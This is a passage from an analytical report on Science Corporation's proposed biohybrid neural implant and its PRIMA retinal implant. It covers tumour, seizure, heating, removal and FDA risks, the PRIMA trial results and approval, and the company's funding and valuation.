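Neither has happened in the four trials. Scans had found no tumour in the 38 patients still taking part at the end of follow-up, which lasted one to two years. *Bridging Regenerative and Restorative Stem Cell Therapies in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) reports no teratomas in any clinical study of iPS cells. These results are reassuring, but if each patient's true risk were 7%, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no tumours in 38 patients, and a slow-growing tumour could take longer than two years to show.

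Science's device would be less likely to carry leftover stem cells into a patient because it would use far fewer cells. If one cell in a million is a leftover stem cell, a high-dose Kyoto patient, with about 11 million cells, would receive around 11 of them. At that rate, a device with 90,000 neurons would have about a 9% chance of containing at least one, and a device with a million neurons would have a 63% chance.

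According to Nakanishi and colleagues, even a few immature cells could matter because a new graft has a poor blood supply at first. Immature cells cope with low oxygen better than neurons do, so they may be the ones that survive. The Kyoto team reduced this risk by sorting its cells and keeping only those with a surface protein called CORIN. CORIN marks midbrain progenitors, so Science would need a different marker for cortical neurons. The mice in Science's study had no tumours, but their grafted neurons came directly from embryonic brains, not from stem cells, so the result is weak evidence about the tumour risk of the human product.

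Two features of the biohybrid device could make a tumour more dangerous. The chip would distort MRI scans most in the tissue right beside it, where a tumour would start. And if a cell hidden from the immune system became cancerous or infected with a virus, the patient's T cells might not detect it.

The likely remedy is a "kill switch", a gene that makes the grafted cells die when the patient takes a particular drug. It would have to work in nearly every cell, because any survivors could be the ones that are dividing. Using it would also destroy the device's connection to the brain.

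### Seizures

A seizure happens when too many neurons fire together. A graft of mostly excitatory neurons could in principle start one if many of the device's lights came on at once. Surgery on the cortex also carries some risk of seizures whatever the surgeon implants, and cells that migrate out of their wells could form connections in unintended places.

The published mouse study doesn't report whether any animals had seizures. A useful next step would be to record brain activity continuously in a larger animal for several months, while gradually lighting more of the graft at once. In a patient, software could limit how many lights flash together, and the chip could shut them off if its electrodes detected the start of a seizure.

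Adding inhibitory neurons might also help. Hong and colleagues found no report of anyone placing them in a biohybrid device, but they have been transplanted into people with epilepsy. The Californian company Neurona Therapeutics makes inhibitory neurons from embryonic stem cells and injects them into the part of the brain where the seizures begin. In the first five patients, who received the lower dose and took anti-rejection drugs, disabling seizures fell by a median of 92% between the seventh and twelfth months. There was no control group, and in 2025 the company announced plans for a phase 3 trial with sham surgery. The results suggest that transplanted neurons can influence human circuits, whether helpfully or harmfully. They don't show that an excitatory graft is safe, because the cells in this trial calm an overactive circuit.

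### Getting fibres into a human brain

In mice, the fibres got through the pia and a second barrier just beneath it, made of the flattened ends of astrocytes.

Human brains are harder to enter than mouse brains because another membrane, the arachnoid, and the layer of fluid beneath it are thick enough in people to hold the device away from the pia. A surgeon would probably have to open the arachnoid wherever the neurons need to touch the brain, working around the blood vessels that run through it. The human cortex is also two to three times as thick as a mouse's, so fibres that reached the same depth would miss more of it.

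Researchers have used enzymes to soften the pia in rats before inserting electrodes. Softening it might let more fibres through, but an enzyme strong enough to loosen the membrane could also weaken nearby blood vessels. The obvious way to test this is in pigs or monkeys, which have folded brains and thicker membranes than rats.

### Are opsins safe in people?

The human body doesn't make the microbial opsins that researchers use, so a patient's immune system could treat them as foreign. The evidence from people comes from blindness trials, in which doctors use a virus to put an opsin gene into surviving retinal cells.

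In 2021 José-Alain Sahel, Botond Roska and colleagues described a 58-year-old man who had been blind for years from retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light-sensing cells. After an injection of the gene and months of training, he could find, touch and count objects on a table while wearing goggles that turned the scene into pulses of amber light. The team saw no inflammation in his eye. Another company, Nanoscope Therapeutics, tested a different opsin in a randomised trial of 27 people. It reported that after a year the treated patients saw better than the sham group, and that the treatment had caused no serious harm.

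Human neurons can make an opsin and respond to light for at least a year or so. But immune reactions are unusually mild in the eye, so they may be stronger on the brain's surface.

Science's design should be safer than those treatments in one respect. An immune attack on the opsin would destroy the graft but spare most of the patient's own cells, which wouldn't carry the opsin. Grafted cells without HLA proteins also wouldn't display opsin fragments to most T cells. The company could avoid using the virus it used in mice by writing the opsin gene into its stem-cell line.

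### Heat and moisture

The tiny lights waste most of their power as heat, but one light on its own is harmless. Under the assumptions in the full device's power budget, it would use about 1.6 microwatts while lit and warm the neuron beside it by roughly 0.1°C.

Heat from the whole chip matters more. If a round chip sends an even flow of heat q into the tissue below, and blood carries none of it away, the temperature at the centre rises by about:

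ΔT = qa / k

Here a is the chip's radius and k is how well tissue conducts heat, about 0.5 watts per metre per degree. For a 25-square-millimetre chip at the BISC team's limit of 0.5 milliwatts per square millimetre, the predicted rise is 2.8°C. Blood flow would lower it, and some heat would escape upwards, so a rise of 1 to 2°C is more likely. Engineers usually try to stay within that range. The grafted neurons would be the warmest cells because they sit inside the chip. Dimmer lights, more sensitive opsins and fewer flashes would reduce the heating.

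The electronics must also stay dry. Ceto and colleagues note that ordinary implants protect their circuits in rigid, bulky sealed cases. A biohybrid chip can't use such a case, because every electrode has to touch its neuron and every light has to shine on a neuron. It needs a transparent coating at most a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, with up to hundreds of thousands of openings for electrodes. Salty fluid that gets in through a single flaw can corrode the circuits or let current leak into the brain.

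Engineers test such coatings in hot salt water. As a rule of thumb, damage happens twice as fast for every 10°C increase, so a chip at 67°C ages about eight times as fast as one at body temperature. At that rate, simulating ten years would take 15 months. A first patient doesn't need a device proven to last ten years, but one that takes a year to connect should last well beyond that first year.

### Taking the device out

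There is less evidence about removing the device than about any of the other problems. In mice, the scaffolds tore out cortex when they were removed, and the same damage in a person could cause a stroke or permanent disability.

Surgeons can't remove injected cells either, and regulators have accepted that in the Parkinson's trials. But a chip can fail in ways that cells can't, and the most important is infection. Bacteria form films on implants, and antibiotics work poorly against these films, so surgeons usually have to remove an infected device. With this one, they might have to choose between leaving an infection on the brain and tearing the cortex to get the device out.

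If the electronics merely stopped working, the surgeon could leave the chip where it was. The company could also design the device in two layers, so that the surgeon could remove the electronics and leave the scaffold and its neurons behind. This would help with a dead battery or a faulty circuit, but not with an infection in the scaffold. A kill switch wouldn't make the scaffold easier to remove, because blood vessels and scar tissue would still hold it in place.

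The first participant could instead be someone with epilepsy who is already due to have the cortex that causes it removed. A surgeon could lay a small device over that cortex, then remove both together some weeks later. Pathologists could then see whether human fibres had grown in, which no scan of a living patient could show clearly. The patient would have to accept an extra operation or a delay in treatment, so an ethics board might refuse. It still seems a safer start than a permanent graft on healthy cortex.

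### Could the device stop Parkinson's disease?

Günel told TechCrunch that doctors currently put in an electrode to stop the tremor but can't stop the disease. He said putting cells back could protect the brain's circuits, and he thinks there is "a good chance" of halting the disease's progression.

His idea has some support. Transplanted dopamine neurons can survive for decades, and some people who received fetal tissue benefited for years. The number of cells isn't an obvious obstacle, since Nakanishi and colleagues estimate that relieving symptoms takes about 100,000 surviving dopamine neurons, which is close to the number of wells in the mouse scaffold. Distance is the bigger difficulty, because axons from a device on the cortex would have to reach the putamen.

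But replacing lost cells doesn't stop whatever killed them. In Parkinson's, a protein called alpha-synuclein misfolds and collects in clumps known as Lewy bodies. When pathologists examined the brains of people who had received fetal tissue more than ten years earlier, they found Lewy bodies in some of the transplanted neurons. The disease had apparently spread from the patients' own cells into young, healthy ones.

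STEM-PD shows the same distinction in living patients. On scans, average dopamine activity rose over a year in the putamen, where the cells were implanted. In the caudate, a neighbouring region that received no cells, activity fell by 3 to 7% in every patient as the disease kept advancing outside the graft.

Parkinson's also damages much more than the dopamine system and causes problems with memory, sleep, digestion and blood pressure. The Kyoto patients' scores for non-movement symptoms did not improve significantly.

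For Günel to be right, the graft would have to do something no transplant has yet been shown to do, such as keep the patient's own neurons alive or block the spread of alpha-synuclein. Researchers have proposed adding both to cell therapy. Science could give its neurons a gene for a protective growth factor, but it hasn't announced plans to. A more realistic hope is that a graft could relieve movement problems for many years while the disease continues.

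### How the FDA would treat it

The FDA calls a product that joins a device with living cells a combination product. It chooses which of its centres leads according to the product's "primary mode of action", the part that contributes most to the treatment. If the neurons treated Parkinson's by releasing dopamine, the centre for biological products would almost certainly lead. If the device helped a paralysed person to type, Science could argue that the electronics contribute most and that the device centre should lead. The company can ask for a formal ruling, which the FDA must make within 60 days.

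The choice of lead centre affects the paperwork more than the evidence, because experts from both centres would examine the product either way. If the biological centre leads, the company files an investigational new drug application. As with a device exemption, the trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The drug application has no equivalent of the non-significant-risk route that the company wants to use for its bare sensor. Yale would also need approval from its biosafety committee, because the cells carry altered genes. FDA guidance recommends following recipients of gene-edited cells for up to 15 years.

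Encelto, which the FDA's biological centre approved in March 2025, is a partial precedent. It is a capsule of gene-modified human cells that a surgeon places in the eye, where the cells release a protein that protects the retina. But Encelto has no electronics, its membrane keeps the cells apart from the patient's tissue, and a surgeon can remove it. Its developer first tested the capsule in people in the early 2000s, about two decades before approval.

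### Is a first patient by March 2028 realistic?

Science Corporation probably won't be able to put anything like the full device into a patient soon. Comparable cell therapies have usually taken about ten years to go from a published method for making the cells to a first patient.

| Programme | Recipe published | First human trial began | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 2014 | 2018 | 4 |
| Neurona (epilepsy) | 2013 | 2022 | 9 |
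| Bemdaneprocel | 2011 | 2021 | 10 |
| STEM-PD | 2012 | 2022 | 10 |

Science's cell line dates from about 2022, so a first patient in March 2028 would come five or six years later. Only the Kyoto programme was faster, and it used cells without gene edits, needed no chip, and had followed monkeys for up to two years after transplant. Science can borrow a lot from these programmes, including methods for purifying and testing cells, so it shouldn't need as long as the pioneers did. But it can't learn from them how to keep neurons alive inside working electronics.

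To meet its target with a first operation in March 2028, Science would have to file with the FDA by about January 2028. Writing up the safety studies could take three months, so they would have to end by October 2027. Tumour studies in animals often run for nine months or more, because tumours can be slow to appear, and they should use the same cells that patients will receive. Those studies would therefore have to start by about January 2027, with a nearly final product. Science hasn't yet published any test of human neurons in its device, or of the complete device.

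The company may be much further along than its publications show. Hodak could also meet the target with something simpler, such as a few thousand neurons on a small chip that a surgeon removes after several weeks. That would be a first, but it wouldn't test most of what the company has promised. For a device meant to stay in place and exchange signals with the brain, around 2030 seems a more reasonable guess.

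Starting early doesn't guarantee useful evidence, either. *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) reports that the earliest stem-cell trial in Parkinson's began in 2016 and treated 12 people, but its results have appeared only in an abstract and a press release. The STEM-PD teams deliberately spaced out their operations and waited six months after the fourth transplant before raising the dose, so treating eight people took more than a year and a half. A biohybrid trial would have at least as much reason to wait between patients, since its grafts would need months to connect and might be impossible to remove safely.

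## What does the company's eye implant show about its brain project?

PRIMA, Science's only medical product on sale, shows that the company can manufacture an implant, complete a clinical trial and win approval to sell the device. It is weak evidence that a sensor containing living neurons will work on the brain, because PRIMA contains no cells and Science bought the technology from another company.

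### How PRIMA works

PRIMA is for people with geographic atrophy, a late stage of age-related macular degeneration. The disease kills the light-sensing cells at the centre of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. People lose the sharp central vision they need for reading but keep some vision around the edges. PRIMA stimulates the bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the light-sensing cells and can survive after those cells die.

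The implant is a silicon chip 2 millimetres square and 0.03 millimetres thick, which a surgeon places under the damaged part of the retina. Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, describe how the system works:

1. A camera on a pair of glasses films whatever the wearer is facing.
2. A pocket computer processes the picture and can enlarge it or raise its contrast.
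3. The glasses project the picture onto the chip in near-infrared light, 30 times a second.
4. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns the light that hits it into a small electric pulse.
5. The pulses stimulate the bipolar cells, and the signal continues through the retina and the optic nerve to the brain.

The near-infrared light carries both the picture and the power, so the chip needs no battery or wire. The wearer can't see this light, and the glasses are transparent, so natural peripheral vision still works.

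The picture is coarse because each pixel is 0.1 millimetres wide and covers about 21 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) of the scene. Someone with 20/20 vision can make out details of 1 arcminute, so the chip's limit should be about 20/420. Participants tested without the camera or zoom averaged 20/417. The whole chip covers only about 7 degrees, roughly the width of a smartphone at arm's length. Hodak compared the view to "looking through a straw" (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*).

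### The trial in 38 people

The main trial, PRIMAvera, took place at 17 sites in five European countries. Surgeons implanted PRIMA in 38 people with an average age of 79. All had geographic atrophy in both eyes and vision of 20/320 or worse in the eye that received the chip. The trial had no control group, so the researchers compared each person's vision with their vision before surgery.

They tested 32 of the 38 people after 12 months. Of the other six, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. On average, the 32 could read 25.5 more letters on a standard eye chart than before surgery when they chose whether to use the glasses, and 24.5 more when they all used them. Each line of the chart has five letters, about four-fifths the size of those on the line above, so a gain of 25.5 letters means reading letters less than a third as large. The best result with the glasses was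 a gain of 59 letters, and the worst was a loss of 16.

Much of this gain seems to depend on the zoom, which could enlarge the picture up to 12 times. Without it, participants' vision averaged 20/417, worse than the 20/320 that would still have qualified someone for the trial. A control group using an ordinary electronic magnifier would have shown how much the implant adds. Holz and colleagues put the typical gain from other low-vision aids at about 12 letters, half of PRIMA's, but that figure comes from earlier research on other patients.

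The improvement depended on using the system. With the glasses off, average vision was the same as before surgery, so natural recovery or practice with the chart is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The evidence that PRIMA improves daily life is weaker. Of the 32 people, 22 reported medium to high satisfaction, but a questionnaire about how poor vision affected their lives showed no change. Holz and colleagues point out that the trial was too small to detect a difference on the questionnaire, which may also be unsuitable for people with so little sight. Science helped fund the trial and analysed its data, though a safety board reviewed them.

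Half of the participants (19 of 38) had at least one serious adverse event related to the surgery or the device, and there were 26 such events in all. The most common were high pressure in the eye (six people) and tears towards the edge of the retina (five people). Four events were severe, but none was life-threatening. Twenty-one happened within two months of surgery, and 20 of those cleared up within another two months.

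The researchers attributed none of the events to the chip alone. Over the year, the area of dead retina grew by an average of 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes, compared with 2.5 in the other eyes, a difference the researchers blamed on the surgery. The extra growth is a drawback even though it didn't measurably worsen average natural vision.

### Why accounts of the trial differ

News reports and company announcements give several success rates for the trial, which measure different things.

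| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 81% | 26 of the 32 people tested gained at least 10 letters |
| 80% | an estimate of how many of all 38 would have gained at least 10 letters |
| 78% | 25 of the 32 gained at least 15 letters |
| 84% | 27 of the 32 could read letters, numbers or words at home with PRIMA |

According to the abstract of the published version, *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025), the 80% figure includes statistical estimates of the results for the six missing people. Counting all six as failures would give 26 of 38, or 68%.

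Some accounts report these figures imprecisely. Science Corp.'s *Science Closes $230 Million Series C to Fund Commercialization of PRIMA BCI* reports that 80% of patients both improved and could read letters, numbers and words. Medical Device Developments separates the 80% and 84% but says the second group "regained the ability to read". The 84% includes people who could make out single letters, so it doesn't mean that most participants could read a book. Hodak did tell TechCrunch that a French patient had finished a 300-page novel.

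### Three years after surgery

In October 2026, Science Corp. (2026) announced results from three years after surgery. Doctors could assess safety in 27 people but vision in only 18. Those 18 gained 29 letters on average, and 14 of them gained at least 15. Three further serious adverse events occurred after the first year, and none was attributed to the device alone.

Hodak said that PRIMA was working better at month 36 than at month six. Month six is a low baseline, because only 20 of the 35 people tested then had gained 10 letters. The rise in the average gain from 24.5 letters at 12 months to 29 at 36 months would be stronger evidence of improvement if the same people had taken both tests. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) makes this objection. If the 18 people tested at 36 months had already gained an average of 29 letters at 12 months, and the other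 14 had gained about 19, the average would have risen from 24.5 to 29 without anyone improving.

The share of people who gained at least 15 letters was 78% both times, so the results are decent evidence that the benefit can last three years, but not that it grows. The announcement doesn't explain why 20 people have no vision result. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean the implant failed, since many participants were around 80 when they joined.

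### Approval and sales

In July 2026, PRIMA received the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. According to Science Corp., the certification company DEKRA issued the mark, which covers 30 European countries.

Approval doesn't guarantee income. Landymore reports that each device will probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so sales will depend on health systems and insurers agreeing to pay. Science is starting sales in Germany and has been applying for reimbursement country by country. A thousand operations a year at $200,000 each would bring in $200 million, but the company doesn't appear to have published any sales figures.

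In the US, Science is seeking a Humanitarian Device Exemption, which is for devices that treat or diagnose conditions affecting no more than 8,000 people a year there. The company has to show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk, but it doesn't have to prove effectiveness to the usual standard, so the route suits a trial with 38 participants and no control group.

Inside BCI's *Science Corporation names Darius Shahida President* (2026) reports that PRIMA has the FDA's Humanitarian Use Device designation, which a company needs before it can apply for an exemption for rare-disease devices. Geographic atrophy affects about five million people worldwide, but Dina, citing TechCrunch, reports that Science persuaded the FDA that advanced macular degeneration in both eyes is uncommon enough to qualify. In October the FDA had not yet decided whether to approve PRIMA. This route should make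 approval easier, but it also limits the device to far fewer American patients than have the disease.

### What carries over to the brain

The eye implant and the brain project overlap most clearly in manufacturing. SiliconANGLE's *Brain-computer interface startup Science raises $230M* (2026) reports that Science makes custom chips for several of its devices at a factory in North Carolina, which it acquired in 2022 and planned to expand with the money it raised in March. Owning the factory lets the company change a chip and test the new version without waiting for a supplier. This should help the brain project, which has to go from 520 electrodes to hundreds of thousands.

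But PRIMA only stimulates cells, while the brain sensor has to record from them. Science's Axon Probes, sensors it sells to neuroscientists for laboratory experiments, are probably better preparation for recording.

PRIMA's durability is also somewhat encouraging. Its chip is too thin for a bulky sealed case, but some of these chips have worked in wet tissue for three years. The biohybrid chip would be harder to protect because it has many openings.

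Science has less experience running trials than PRIMA's record suggests. The technology began with Daniel Palanker at Stanford University, and Rani (2024) reports that Science bought it in April 2024 from the French company Pixium Vision, which was in liquidation. Science Corp.'s *PRIMA Clinical Trial Data Safety Monitoring Board Votes to Recommend PRIMA Device* (2024) dates the safety board's recommendation to 13 November 2024. If the board had everyone's 12-month results by then, surgeons had finished implanting the chips by about November 2023, months before Science bought the technology.

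Holz and colleagues credit Science with designing the trial, but judging by these dates, Pixium must have done most of the early work. Science still gained useful experience by completing the follow-up, analysing the results and preparing the application for European approval. Its newer trials are better evidence of whether it can start a trial from scratch. In March it planned to try PRIMA in two inherited eye diseases, Stargardt disease and retinitis pigmentosa, at the Sydney Eye Hospital, and it has since begun testing people with Stargardt disease.

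Experience with regulators will help in similar ways, because Science now has staff who have assembled safety evidence and documented how they make an implant. But working on PRIMA's application wouldn't have taught them how to test a batch of gene-edited neurons.

The surgical risks differ too. Most of PRIMA's complications were known risks of retinal surgery that doctors could usually treat, while bleeding or infection on the brain can kill. PRIMA's results also can't show whether transplanted neurons will connect, because the implant stimulates the patient's own bipolar cells, which were already connected within the retina.

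Science had another eye project much closer to the biohybrid design, the Science Eye, which Rani describes as combining optogenetic gene therapy with an implanted panel of microLEDs. Some of that work may be useful in the brain project, but Science's March 2026 announcement, which lists its main programmes, doesn't mention the Science Eye. The eye implant that reached patients was one Science bought, so it doesn't show that the company can take its own inventions that far.

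### Where the money comes from

Science has paid for its work mainly with investors' money. It raised $230 million in March 2026, and Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, reported that the deal valued the company at $1.5 billion. In November it raised another $400 million. Stan notes that the company didn't disclose a valuation, but a person familiar with the deal told TechCrunch it was $3.5 billion.

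The reported funding totals don't quite match. Bloomberg put the total at $489 million in March, and the company's own figure was about $490 million. Adding $400 million gives about $890 million, but Stan and Dina both report more than $900 million. Science may have raised a little money between the two rounds or rounded the November figure down. The gap is only a little over 1% of the total, too small to affect any conclusion about the company's finances.

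Science hasn't disclosed how much it spends on PRIMA or the biohybrid project. PRIMA seems to be the priority. The March announcement names PRIMA's sales and trials in its title, and mentions the biohybrid work alongside the chip factory and Vessel, a life-support system. The November money is for expanding PRIMA in Europe and preparing a US launch, as well as research, manufacturing and the biohybrid project. Even a tenth of the November round would be $40 million, so the brain project could be a small part of the budget and still have plenty of money.

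Sales of PRIMA, the company's eye implant, could fund years of brain research that earns nothing. But if health systems refuse to pay for PRIMA or the FDA rejects it, the company might cut the brain research first to protect its only medical product.

### What the valuation means

A start-up's valuation is usually the price of one share in the latest funding round multiplied by the total number of shares. It isn't the amount of money the company has, or a price anyone has offered for the whole company. Investors in these rounds often get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold, so their shares can be worth more than ordinary shares.

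Part of the rise in the company's valuation from $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion may be the new cash. Bloomberg's $1.5 billion figure includes the $230 million raised in March. If the $3.5 billion figure from November also includes the new money, investors valued the existing company at $3.1 billion, about twice its value eight months earlier.

In those eight months, PRIMA won European approval, went on sale and produced its three-year results, while Science published no new experiments from the biohybrid project. PRIMA and general enthusiasm for brain implants therefore seem more likely reasons for the increase than the biohybrid project. Investors may have seen unpublished results from that project, but the price of the whole company can't show how much they paid for it.
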